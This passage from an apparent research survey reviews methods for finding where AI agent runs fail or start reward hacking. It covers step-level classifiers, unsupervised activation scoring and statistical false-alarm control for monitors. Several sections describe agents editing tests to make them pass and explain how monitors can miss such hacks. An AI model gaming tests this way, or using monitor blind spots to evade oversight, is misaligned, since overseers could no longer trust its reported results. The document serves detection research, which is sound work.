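In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a prefix classifier to find the decisive step in ordinary task failures. They started from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open language model, and used AFTraj-2K, a collection of 1,158 sound runs and 1,114 failed ones, averaging about 12 steps. Dubey's statistical monitor caught few of the failures in this collection.

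Zhang and colleagues created some of the failed runs by inserting an error at a known step in a successful run. For the runs that failed naturally, GPT-5.4 proposed decisive steps, and three further calls to the same model checked each proposal. The researchers kept a label only if at least two of the three checks found that the step was a real error, that it decided the outcome and that no earlier step had already done so.

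In the first of two training stages, the model is trained on pairs of prefixes from the same failed run. One prefix stops just before the decisive step and is labelled "continue", while the other includes that step and is labelled "alarm". Because both share the same task, agents and history, the model has to distinguish them by the decisive step rather than by recognizing a difficult task or an error-prone agent.

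In the second stage, the model earns a reward for each verdict. Correctly accepting a sound prefix earns 1, and confusing sound with unsound costs 1. For a correct alarm, part of the reward depends on naming the responsible agent and part on the distance between the named step $\hat{k}$ and the labelled step $k^*$:

$$r_{\text{step}} = \exp\left(-\frac{(\hat{k} - k^*)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

With $\sigma = 1$, for example, an exact answer scores 1, an answer one step off scores 0.61, and an answer three steps off scores 0.01. This partial credit lets the model learn from near misses.

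When Zhang and colleagues replaced the pairs with ordinary prefixes in the first stage, the final Exact-F1 score fell from 66.4 to 40.5. Exact-F1 counts an alarm as correct only if it identifies the exact decisive step, and it penalizes alarms on sound runs.

| Type of task | Failed runs with an inserted error | Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, prompted | AgentForesight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
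| Coding | 100% | 38.2 | 49.3 | 78.9 |
| Mathematics | 84% | 10.4 | 50.3 | 77.4 |
| Web research and other tool use | 31% | 14.0 | 41.8 | 48.7 |

AgentForesight scores nearly 30 points lower on the tasks where most errors arose naturally than on the others. Those tasks also differ in other ways, and their labels are less certain, so some of the drop would probably occur for any method. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which was not trained on these data, drops by only 8 or 9 points. AgentForesight's lead over it shrinks from at least 27 points to 7. Much of what AgentForesight learned therefore seems specific to inserted errors.

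The clearest benefit of training is fewer false alarms. AgentForesight raised a false alarm in 2.4% of sound runs, compared with 43% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 86% for GPT-4.1. It named the exact step in 60% of failed runs, slightly more than DeepSeek's 54%. A simpler method used the same labels but only trained the model to reproduce the right answers. It reached an Exact-F1 of 61.0 but still raised false alarms in 38% of sound runs.

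In three of AgentForesight's four false alarms, an agent checking a mathematical answer received a message that the answer was wrong, then found and corrected its own slip. AgentForesight had already raised the alarm by then. If it had waited for a second rejection, it might have avoided these three false alarms.

That would add to an existing delay. Of the 125 alarms on failed runs, 3 came before the decisive step, 50 came at it, 44 came one step later and 28 came later still. AgentForesight names the exact step as soon as it happens in 29% of failed runs, and DeepSeek does so in 41%. The delay matters only for live monitoring.

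When AgentForesight flagged the wrong step, it was usually off by one, and some of these errors are debatable. In one run, an agent had to say whether Cypress and Ajuga are both genera. It answered "Yes" without looking anything up, then repeated the answer in the next step. The label is on the repetition, but AgentForesight flagged the original guess, which most auditors would probably prefer.

Zhang and colleagues also report that AgentForesight named the right step in 57.7% of cases on Who&When, compared with 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Those percentages can't come from the same number of runs. They fit 15 of 26 and 16 of 42, so each model may have been scored only on the runs where it raised an alarm. If so, counting the failures AgentForesight missed could erase its lead on this benchmark.

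### HackTrace and the choice of label

For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang and colleagues built the largest labelled collection for reward hacking, with 173,561 coding runs by Qwen3-8B of at most three turns each. The prompts encouraged shortcuts, with instructions to make the tests pass "by any means necessary". In one setting the agent could edit the tests, and in the other it could change only its solution. With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, only 0.9% of runs contained a shortcut.

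Jiang and colleagues labelled attempted shortcuts. To test how much this choice mattered, they also trained the same kinds of classifier on successful shortcuts. Where the agent could edit the tests, the classifiers trained on successes detected attempts with an AUROC of 0.13 to 0.65, and most scored well below chance. Those trained on attempts scored 0.95 or higher.

The training data largely explain this. Of the 11,003 training runs in which the agent attempted a shortcut with editable tests, only 294 succeeded, so labelling by success marked 97% of the attempts as clean. Removing the failed attempts from the clean examples helped only partly, so mislabelling isn't the whole explanation. With read-only tests, most attempts succeeded and the choice of label mattered less.

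The choice between labelling attempted hacks and labelling successful ones matters even more for locating an onset. Whether a hack succeeds can depend on later steps, so a prefix classifier trained on success would have to predict those steps. Training on attempts avoids this problem because an attempt is already in the transcript when it happens.

The classifiers also need to be tested on problems they weren't trained on. Three problems account for 80% of the successful shortcuts in the test runs with editable tests. A classifier trained on other runs of those problems could score well just by recognizing the problems, much as the lookup table did with *AgentDrift*'s fictional users. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained on 375 problems and tested on 315 others.

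The main classifier scores the activations for every token the agent writes and averages the eight highest scores. It reached an AUROC of 0.987 at the end of the final turn, or 0.997 when combined with other activation scores and simple features of the finished files. It also worked on unfinished turns, though less well.

| Share of the final turn written | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.794 |
| 25% | 0.833 |
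| 50% | 0.917 |
| 75% | 0.949 |
| 100% | 0.987 |

Nobody marked where in the turn each shortcut begins, so this result may not show early detection. At the 25% mark, the agent may already have deleted a test, or the classifier may be predicting that it will. Jiang and colleagues state that their evaluation doesn't measure how far ahead of a shortcut's onset the classifier responds. The labels also describe only the final files, so a run can count as clean if the agent edits a test and later restores it.

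The scores also depend on whether the training data included similar hacks. When Jiang and colleagues left out one type of shortcut during training, AUROC stayed at 0.99 for shortcuts in the solution but fell to 0.76–0.82 for tampering with tests. On a different set of programming problems, their main classifier scored only 0.634.

### Whole-transcript detection in RH-Detect

Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, tested whether detection works across many kinds of reward hacking. They combined 92,761 entries from eleven public datasets and tested six language models on 5,021 responses from six of the datasets. Without special training, each model read a task and a response, then estimated the probability of reward hacking.

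The best complete result was an AUROC of 0.962, with 93% of verdicts correct. But on two datasets of agent runs with several rounds of tool use, the four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. These datasets also differ in their tasks and types of hack, so run length may not be the cause of the drop. Quan and colleagues left out transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens, which excludes many of the long runs where an auditor most needs help.

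They also trained classifiers on all but one of the six datasets and tested them on the one left out. This improved the average AUROC for five of the six datasets. They kept identical prompts from appearing in both training and test data, since several datasets pair a hacked and a clean response to the same prompt.

*RH-Detect* has one label per response, so it can't measure whether a model that detects a hacked run can also locate where the hack began. An auditor could apply one of these classifiers to successive prefixes and take the first positive as the onset, but training on whole-run labels prepares classifiers poorly for this. If every prefix of a hacked run inherits the run's label, the opening steps of the coding run, in which the agent lists files and reads code, are labelled as reward hacking.

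## Working with few step labels

An auditor is far more likely to have one label per run, or none, than a label for every step. Several kinds of evidence that are easier to collect can substitute for step labels, but each has its own bias.

### Why step labels are scarce

Reading takes up most of the labelling time. Experts spent 84 hours labelling Who&When, or about 27 minutes per run, although most of the runs are short. Zhang and colleagues explain that when an agent failed to find a fact on the web, the labeller had to visit the same sites to find out whether the fact was missing or the agent had overlooked it. Longer runs require more of this work. The 1,794 coding runs in *Failure as a Process* (2026), where errors typically came early, contain more than 63,000 steps, and the paper describes labelling them by hand alone as prohibitively expensive.

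Misbehavior is also rare, so labellers read many clean runs to find one onset. If 2% of runs contain a hack and nobody knows which, collecting 50 onsets requires reading about 2,500 runs. At 27 minutes each, that takes more than 1,100 hours. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes HackBench, a set of 169 research runs that contain reward hacking. The median run has 264 commands and over a million characters, and the median number of hacking commands is one.

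Labellers agree much less about where a run went wrong than about whether it did. Jiang and colleagues had an outside annotator check 305 of the coding runs in *HACKTRACE* without seeing the existing labels, and report 97.0% agreement on whether the agent had attempted a shortcut and 78.5% on the exact kind. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), which covers agents that operate a desktop computer, pairs of annotators agreed 89% to 99% of the time on whether a run had completed its task. But on LongRCA Bench, Zhang and colleagues found that pairs of annotators chose the same step only 40% of the time, and steps within five of each other only 50% of the time.

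Some projects report higher annotator agreement on steps, partly because of how they collect the labels. In *CodeTracer* (2026), annotators start from the failing test and work backwards by a fixed procedure, with access to the reference solution. They reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.73 on the step with the critical error. *Failure as a Process* reports 0.78 to 0.94 for its main labels, but Claude Opus 4.6 drafted all of them. Both annotators reviewed the same draft, which may account for some of their agreement.

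Labels for reward hacking also disagree because of how the term is defined. *BenchShield* notes that benchmarks differ on whether a failed exploit counts, and on whether an honest solution counts if the agent first tried an exploit and gave up. An auditor who pools labels from two such benchmarks will train a classifier on two different definitions of onset.

### Errors inserted at a known step

When step labels are scarce, the strongest substitute is an error that researchers put into a run themselves, because they know where it is. *TrajAD* (2026), for example, pairs good runs with altered versions and labels the first bad step in each altered version.

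Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, built more than 2,000 labelled runs in two ways. In successful runs, they picked steps at random, had the language model DeepSeek-R1 corrupt the action and reran the task from there. If the rerun failed, they used the corrupted step as the label. For failed runs, they gave DeepSeek-R1 the correct answer and had it propose a better action for each step in turn, starting with the first. They labelled the earliest step whose correction made the rerun succeed.

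They then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on these runs. When the model wasn't given the answer to the agents' task, its accuracy at naming the decisive step on Who&When rose from 5.6% to 37.3% on the short runs and from 3.4% to 20.7% on the long ones. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 38.8% and 19.0%. So training on manufactured labels helped with natural failures. But both collections take questions from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, so some of the tasks may have been familiar.

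The second procedure can place an error too early, because a rerun may succeed by luck. Suppose the real error is at step 11 and a rerun from any earlier step has a 10% chance of avoiding it. The search tries the ten earlier steps first, so the chance that at least one rerun succeeds is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%.

*StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) produced most of its training data without reruns. It gave a language model a failed run and asked it to write a different failed run for the same question and name the step with the root cause. This produced 1,564 training runs for the short part of Who&When and 2,604 for the long part. The method takes little compute, but no agent carried out the new runs, so each label records only the intended location of the error.

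The trained network, also called StepFinder, lowers a step's score the later it comes in the run. This penalty raised accuracy from 27.0% to 29.6% on the short runs and from 20.1% to 23.0% on the long ones. It could easily reduce accuracy on reward hacking, because hacks can start late. In the short research runs where a judge identified when hacks began, the median onset was 71% of the way through.

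HackBench applies insertion to reward hacking. Agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, so HackBench adds 128 synthetic hacks to the 41 natural ones. It inserts the hacking commands into a real run, keeps the agent's original commands, and changes only the later outputs that the hack would have affected.

An inserted hack of this kind has no build-up like the agent opening the test file at step 8 of the coding run, and the agent never adapts its later work to the hack. A classifier trained on these runs could learn to detect commands that don't fit their surroundings, and might then miss an agent that prepared its hack over several steps.

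Generating the whole transcript avoids the visible join, but the result needs checking. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed generated coding runs and accepted about 81% of them.

### Labels written by a model

A language model can label real runs, which avoids the need for artificial errors. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model labels a run in three to five seconds, at a fraction of a cent per call. Two models gave the same answer 91% of the time, but the comparison covered only 22 answers. Agreement also doesn't establish accuracy, because two models that miss the same kinds of error can choose the same wrong step.

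Models don't always report high confidence in these labels. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used a separate instance of Claude to label each run, and Claude rated its confidence as high for only 38 of 95 runs.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) uses 103 coding transcripts in which GLM-5 labeled each sentence-length segment as reward hacking or not. GLM-5's labels had an F1 of 0.784 against human labels. That is probably accurate enough to train a classifier to recognize hacking, but it is less reliable for locating onsets, because one early false positive can shift the onset.

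A classifier trained on a judge's labels can average out the judge's random mistakes, but it will learn the systematic ones. If the judge tends to pick the conspicuous report at the end of a run over the less noticeable edit that led to it, more labels from that judge won't help. An auditor can check for this by having people label a few dozen of the same runs and seeing whether the judge's onsets are later than theirs on average.

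### Outcome labels and SOAP

An outcome label records only whether a run failed or contained a hack. Tests and graders can often supply these labels automatically, and people agree on them. But a classifier trained to separate good runs from bad ones learns anything that differs between them. Agents edit tests mostly when a test keeps failing, so the classifier could rate the failed tests at step 3 of the coding run as suspicious as the edit at step 9.

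*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (October 2026) presents SOAP, a method that learns from a reference collection of only failed runs, with no labels for the step where each run went wrong. The method and its tests concern task failure, not misbehavior.

SOAP passes each transcript through an open language model, such as Qwen3.5-9B, and averages the activations over the tokens of each step $t$ to get a vector $v_t$. It stacks the vectors from all the reference runs into a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which ranks directions by how much of the matrix each accounts for. Because most steps in a failed run are sound, the top directions mainly describe ordinary work.

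SOAP then selects a band $C$ of neighboring directions $u_c$ from the first 20 and measures how strongly a step lies along them:

$$q(v_t) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \langle v_t, u_c\rangle^2, \qquad S_t = \frac{1}{q(v_t)}.$$

A step that resembles ordinary work has a large $q$ and therefore a low score $S_t$. With two directions, projections of 0.4 and 0.2 give $q = 0.10$ and a score of 10, while projections of 0.2 and 0.1 give $q = 0.025$ and a score of 40.

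### Passing the evidence back

The highest-scoring step is often a consequence of the error, a problem the researchers call downstream contamination. In one run, a team of agents had to find the cheapest way to mail a DVD to Colombia. At step 8, the browsing agent opened FedEx's rate form and returned it empty. The lead agent recorded that it had the FedEx information, and the team repeated itself without progress for another 65 steps. The final search, at step 73, scored 2.65, slightly higher than step 8, which scored 2.59.

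To correct for this, SOAP uses the model's attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier token as it processes a new one. Let $w_{i,t}$ be the share of step $t$'s attention to earlier steps that goes to step $i$. SOAP averages the scores of the later steps that drew on step $i$, and adds part of that average to step $i$'s own score:

$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

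In the DVD run, this raised step 8 to 2.74 and left step 73 at 2.65.

A three-step example shows how the correction works. Suppose an agent reads the wrong column of a sales table, adds up the figures and reports an impossible total. The base scores are 5, 4 and 7, so the report looks worst. Step 2 can draw only on step 1. Step 3 gives 75% of its attention to step 1 and 25% to step 2. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the score of step 1 becomes

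$$5 + 0.6 \times \frac{1 \times 4 + 0.75 \times 7}{1 + 0.75} = 8.17.$$

| Step | Base score | Corrected, all attention shares | Corrected, largest share only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the wrong column | 5 | 8.17 | 8.30 |
| 2. Adds up the figures | 4 | 8.20 | 4.00 |
| 3. Reports the total | 7 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

After the correction, the report no longer ranks first, but step 2 narrowly outranks step 1. Only step 3 draws on step 2, so its weight cancels out of the average. Step 2 therefore gets full credit for a score of 7, even though it receives only a quarter of the attention.

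SOAP can prevent this by letting each step pass its evidence back only to the earlier steps it drew on most. With a limit of one earlier step, all the evidence from step 3 goes to step 1, which then ranks clearly first. On the short Who&When runs, SOAP was right 47.6% of the time with this limit and 40.2% without any limit. Looser limits worked better on other collections.

The correction is fairly imprecise even with the limit. In one of the short runs, it moved the top score from an error message to the faulty code that caused the error, as intended. But it also raised the score of a later request to open a web link from 15.8 to 28.6, close to the faulty code's 30.4.

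### SOAP and its rivals on the same runs

SOAP's developers tested it on Who&When and two other collections of failed runs, CORRECT-Error and TraceElephant. They used 30% of each as unlabelled reference runs, 20% to choose SOAP's settings and 50% for testing. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each method identified the decisive step without access to the answer to the agents' task. All methods use Qwen3.5-9B except where noted.

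| Method | Who&When, short | Who&When, long | CORRECT-Error | TraceElephant, generated teams | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random step | 12.1 | 5.1 | – | 8.6 | 5.2 |
| Prompted, whole transcript | 17.5 | 11.5 | 33.5 | 4.7 | 1.4 |
| Prompted, ErrorProbe | 39.7 | 21.8 | 55.0 | 23.3 | 20.3 |
| Prompted, ErrorProbe with GPT-5 | 49.2 | 16.1 | – | 26.4 | 20.3 |
| Supervised on synthetic runs, StepFinder | 15.9 | 13.3 | 30.0 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
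| Supervised on real labels, simple classifier | 43.9 | 20.7 | – | 18.6 | 17.4 |
| One-class, OAT | 16.7 | 10.1 | 56.5 | 15.4 | 18.8 |
| SOAP | 47.6 | 34.5 | 61.8 | 35.7 | 23.2 |

SOAP does best in every column except the first, but the test sets are small. Each test on the long Who&When runs uses only 29 of them, so one run changes the score by 3.4 percentage points. Newer judges may also match SOAP. In separate tests by Zheng and colleagues on part of Who&When, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5 with simple prompts scored slightly higher than SOAP does here.

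SOAP's developers ran all the rival methods themselves, under conditions that favored SOAP. They fitted SOAP to failed runs from each collection and chose its settings separately for each. They trained OAT on successful runs from MCP-Atlas and StepFinder on its own synthetic runs, using the recommended settings for both. They also replaced the part of StepFinder that turns text into numbers. In their tests, StepFinder scored 15.9% on the short runs and 13.3% on the long ones. StepFinder's own developers, who tuned it separately for the short and long runs, reported 29.6% and 23.0%. SOAP still beats those higher figures, but by much less.

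SOAP also needs some step labels. Its developers chose the settings that worked best on the labelled 20%, about 25 short and 12 long runs from Who&When. The options included 210 bands of directions at each layer of the model. An auditor with no labelled runs couldn't choose the settings this way, and a poor choice can lower accuracy. On one collection, the wrong limit on passing evidence back cut accuracy from 23.2% to 15.9%, below the 21.0% that SOAP reached with no correction.

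The simple classifier in the table learned from those same labelled runs, so it gives the fairest comparison of supervised and unsupervised methods. With so few labels, using them to tune SOAP beat training a classifier on them by 4 to 17 points. This advantage may not hold with hundreds of labelled runs, because a classifier would then have a much better chance of learning which of its 4,096 inputs matter.

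The correction for downstream contamination is a prominent part of the method, but it helped much only on the short Who&When runs, where it added 8.5 points. On the other four sets, it added 0.4 to 2.3 points. A simple preference for earlier steps added only 1.6 points on the short runs, so the attention weights seem to carry useful information there. The long runs gained only 1.2 points from the correction, even though errors have more time to spread in them.

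Knowing that the reference runs failed may not matter much either. When the developers replaced them with new GPT-4o runs, an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, accuracy on the short runs fell only from 47.6% to 46.6%. It fell further, from 45.5% to 38.1%, when a different open model read the transcripts. Even random directions gave 33.3% with Qwen3.5-9B after the developers chose new settings on the labelled runs.

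An auditor using SOAP on reward hacking would probably want reference runs known to contain hacks, but a grader that accepts hacks can't identify those runs. There might also be less evidence for the correction to use, because a failed action often leads to error messages and retries, whereas a successful hack makes the following steps look better. For example, all 20 tests pass after the edit at step 9 of the coding run.

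### Progress advantage

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Li et al., 2026) locates errors without a reference collection. It compares a model trained with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behavior more likely, with an earlier version of the same model.

Reinforcement learning usually rewards good outcomes while limiting how far the model moves from its earlier version. If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the earlier version and $\beta$ is the strength of that limit, the best possible trained model $\pi^*$ chooses action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability

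$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{A(s,a)/\beta}.$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the trained model's average action in that situation. Taking logarithms gives

$$A(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Oh and colleagues score each token by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before training, which they call the progress advantage. The value is 1.1 if training raised the token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, and −1.1 if training lowered it from 0.3 to 0.1. They combine the token values within each step and identify the step with the lowest score as the error.

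On the long Who&When runs, this method did about as well as AgenTracer, which needed thousands of synthetic labels. That is impressive for a method with no training of its own, but AgenTracer is right in only about a fifth of those runs. The method may have used labels indirectly, because Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token values for each task.

The method requires two versions of a model, and developers rarely publish the exact earlier version. Using the public base model instead can make the score much less useful. Oh and colleagues tested this on a puzzle game with a model they had trained themselves, using the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. The chosen attempt always succeeded when they used the true earlier version, but the choice beat a random pick by only 4.1 points when they used the public base model. In a second game, where moves involved chance,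 the two worked about equally well.

A model can predict outcomes from another agent's transcripts. A small Gemma model predicted whether customer-service runs by two Qwen models would succeed, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.73.

The method has a more basic problem with reward hacking, because the advantage measures progress towards whatever the training rewarded. If the training environments had weak tests and the model learned to edit them, the method would give the edit at step 9 a high score, as if it were good work. The method is better suited to finding honest mistakes.

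### Which approach to use

A trained classifier should outperform other methods when an auditor has hundreds of labelled onsets, the agent and its tasks stay the same, and the suspected hack resembles the labelled ones. All three conditions matter. Even the main *HACKTRACE* classifier, with its many thousands of labelled runs, did much worse on a different set of programming problems.

A few dozen labelled runs are probably better used to choose a judge's prompt or SOAP's settings, with some kept back for testing. SOAP adapts quickly to a new agent. It takes under a second to fit, and on the short Who&When runs it reached 43.4% with only 12 unlabelled reference runs. A prompted judge needs no refitting, so it is the natural choice when the agent or its tasks change every few weeks.

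An auditor who knows what kind of hack to look for but has no examples can reasonably train on inserted hacks, provided that the test set contains natural ones. Inserted hacks are little use against an unknown kind of misbehavior, because someone has to think of a hack before inserting it. A one-class model can flag misbehavior nobody anticipated, but it needs reference runs that are free of that misbehavior. Without such runs, the remaining option is a capable judge with broad instructions, and someone needs to check its answers by hand.

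## False alarms over many steps and many transcripts

An auditor who runs any of these methods over an archive has many chances to raise a false alarm. These chances multiply across the steps in each transcript, the transcripts in the collection, and the kinds of misbehavior or monitors the auditor tries, and each of these three levels needs its own correction.

### From steps to transcripts

Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of honest steps. If its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a clean transcript of 200 steps is

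$$1 - 0.99^{200} = 0.87.$$

Errors are rarely independent, though. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that without an assumption about dependence, the false alarm rate per transcript can lie anywhere between the rate per step and that rate times the number of steps. For this monitor the range is 1% to 100%, so the auditor has to measure the rate on whole transcripts.

A monitor flags a run exactly when the run's highest score passes the threshold, so the auditor needs only the highest score from each clean run. With 1,000 clean runs, for example, the auditor sets the threshold so that only ten of those scores exceed it. The monitor will then flag about 1% of clean runs, however its errors cluster within a run.

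Yeh and colleagues use an OAT threshold that about 20% of the steps in successful runs exceed. This controls only the false-alarm rate per step. If the errors were independent, a clean run of seven steps would have a 79% chance of at least one flagged step. That does little harm when every run is known to have failed, as in their tests, but it makes the threshold useless for deciding which runs are bad.

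Another option is to divide the allowed rate by the number of steps, which is called a Bonferroni correction. *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies image generators, proves that this also controls false alarms over a whole run if the old and new clean runs are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. But a 5% limit over 200 steps leaves 0.025% for each step, and estimating a cutoff that extreme takes at least 3,999 clean runs. A threshold on a run's highest score needs only 19. Both guarantees hold on average over the possible sets of clean runs.

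### Betting against a clean run

A live auditor may want to weigh the evidence after every step and stop as soon as it is strong enough. Ordinary significance tests don't allow this. They report a p-value, the chance of evidence at least this strong if nothing is wrong. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking the p-value will eventually reject even a true hypothesis. In *Who Drifted* (2026), a standard test applied repeatedly to streams of evaluation scores raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another, compared with 3% for an e-process, which allows repeated checking.

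An e-process is easiest to understand as a bet. The auditor starts with a stake of 1 and bets at each step that the run is bad, at odds that would be fair if the run were clean. On a clean run, the expected value of the stake never exceeds 1, whenever the auditor stops. Ville's inequality then limits how often a clean run can make the auditor rich. If $E_t$ is the stake after step $t$,

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any step}) \le \alpha.$$

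Raising an alarm when the stake reaches 20 therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5% per transcript, for runs of any length, as long as the odds are fair.

Suppose a monitor flags 10% of steps in clean runs and 40% in bad ones. A flag multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1, or 4, and an unflagged step multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or 2/3. On a clean run the average multiplier is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2/3 = 1, so the bet is fair.

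Now suppose the monitor flags steps 8, 9, 11 and 12 of the coding run. The bet is designed for a run that is bad from the start, so the stake shrinks to 0.06 over the seven honest steps. It recovers only to 10 by step 12, which is too low to raise an alarm.

CUSUM avoids this problem by never letting its sum fall below zero. But it will raise a false alarm on any clean run that is long enough, so its users control the average run length instead. The auditor can keep the per-transcript limit on false alarms by splitting the stake into twelfths, one for each possible onset, and betting each part only from its step onward. The total then reaches 47 at step 12 and raises the alarm. Ville's inequality still applies because an average of fair bets is also a fair bet.

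*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of bet to stop coding agents that were heading for task failure. The method learns short, readable rules for flagging a step, such as that the agent has repeated an action and the tool call has failed. On software repair tasks with a small model, Ministral 3 8B, it reduced token use by 34%. Of the runs it let finish, 21.6% gave correct results, up from 18.3% without the monitor, but it also stopped 13.6% of the runs that would have succeeded. These percentages fit a test of 120 runs in which the monitor stopped 3 of the 22 that would have succeeded, so the false-alarm rate is very uncertain.

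### E-valuator

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, turn the step scores of any judge into alarms with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. "Bad" here means that the run will end in a wrong answer, so this is again about task failure. If $S_1, \dots, S_t$ are the scores so far, the evidence is the density ratio

$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{bad}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(S_1, \dots, S_t)}.$$

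A value of 8 means that the observed scores are eight times as likely in a failed run as in a successful one. If both densities were known exactly, $M_t$ would be an e-process, and no other e-process would grow faster on average in failed runs.

Since nobody knows the densities, E-valuator estimates the ratio with a simple classifier for each step number, trained on runs with one label each. If $g$ is the classifier's probability that the run will succeed and $\pi$ is the share of successful runs in the training data, then

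$$M_t \approx \frac{1-g}{g} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, if 80% of runs succeed but the classifier gives this one a 20% chance, the ratio is 4 × 4 = 16.

With estimated odds the bet may not be fair, so a threshold of $1/\alpha$ can let through too many false alarms. E-valuator instead records the highest $M_t$ in each of $n$ further successful runs, sorts these values from lowest to highest, and uses the value at the smallest rank $k$ for which

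$$P(\text{Binomial}(n, 1-\alpha) \ge k) \le \delta.$$

The false-alarm rate per transcript is then at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$. This holds even if the classifiers are poor, though E-valuator then catches fewer bad runs.

Sadhuka and colleagues tested this on six sets of mathematics problems and factual questions. These are the results on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, with an allowed false-alarm rate of 40%.

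| Method | False alarms | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 60% | 84% |
| Density ratio, threshold from Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Judge score, threshold from clean runs | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

Among the methods that stayed within the 40% limit, E-valuator caught the most failures. But that limit is far too loose for an audit, and this comparison doesn't show how the methods rank at 1%.

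An independent comparison, *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), was less favorable to E-valuator. It tested E-valuator against a single raw-score threshold, set using complete safe runs, at detecting mathematical errors and harmful outputs. The simple threshold was competitive and raised alarms earlier. A version of E-valuator that relied on Ville's inequality exceeded the allowed false-alarm rate on one model, both when that rate was 5% and when it was 10%.

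The two papers probably disagree about simple thresholds because their judges differ. The judges in Sadhuka and colleagues' tests were weak, with AUROCs from 0.59 to 0.70, so there was more to gain from combining scores across steps. Schirmer and colleagues' result on speed can mislead because they measured delay only in the runs that each monitor caught. A monitor that catches additional difficult cases late will therefore look slower than one that misses them.

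### The number of clean runs

The guarantee has a minimum price. A threshold taken from clean runs can't be higher than the highest score among them. The chance that all $n$ clean runs score below the true cutoff is $(1-\alpha)^n$, and this has to be no more than $\delta$. Therefore

$$n \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}.$$

| Allowed false-alarm rate per transcript | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence |
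|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

With fewer runs, E-valuator sets the threshold to infinity and never raises an alarm. Gao encountered this with a monitor that predicted task failure in a browser agent. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.87, but Gao had only 23 independent clean tasks for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm rate. Repeated attempts at the same task don't count as independent, so an auditor can't reach 299 by running 30 tasks ten times each.

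These are minimums for setting the threshold, and E-valuator needs additional labelled runs to train its classifiers. With the minimum number of runs, the threshold is the highest score in the clean set. This is dangerous when the misbehavior is reward hacking, because E-valuator counts every successful run as clean. If one of the 299 runs contains an undetected hack and has the highest score, its score becomes the threshold, and similar hacks will go unnoticed.

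### Thousands of transcripts

Even with a correct threshold, a 1% false-alarm rate produces about 100 false flags in 10,000 clean transcripts. To correct for the size of the collection, the auditor can first give each transcript a p-value by comparing its highest score with those of $n$ clean runs:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of clean runs that score at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose five of ten transcripts have p-values of 0.001, 0.0052, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.024, and the other five have p-values above 0.1. With $m = 10$ transcripts and a limit of $\alpha = 0.05$, three common procedures give different results.

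| Procedure | Rule for the $k$-th smallest p-value | Transcripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Flag if at most $\alpha/m$ | 1 |
| Holm | Flag if at most $\alpha/(m-k+1)$, stopping at the first failure | 2 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Find the largest $k$ with a p-value of at most $k\alpha/m$, and flag the first $k$ | 5 |

Bonferroni and Holm both control the familywise error rate, the chance of even one false flag, here at 5%. Holm never flags fewer transcripts, so there is little reason to prefer Bonferroni. Benjamini–Hochberg controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false.

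False-discovery control suits a review queue, because a false flag takes some reading time and the auditor mostly needs to know how much of the queue will be false flags. Familywise control is better when every flag has serious consequences, such as a public accusation that a particular model cheated.

Bonferroni and Benjamini–Hochberg both need many clean runs, because a p-value computed from $n$ clean runs can't be lower than $1/(n+1)$. For 10,000 transcripts at the 0.05 level, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.000005, which takes 199,999 clean runs. Benjamini–Hochberg needs fewer when many transcripts have low p-values. With 2,995 clean runs, it flags either no transcripts or at least 67.

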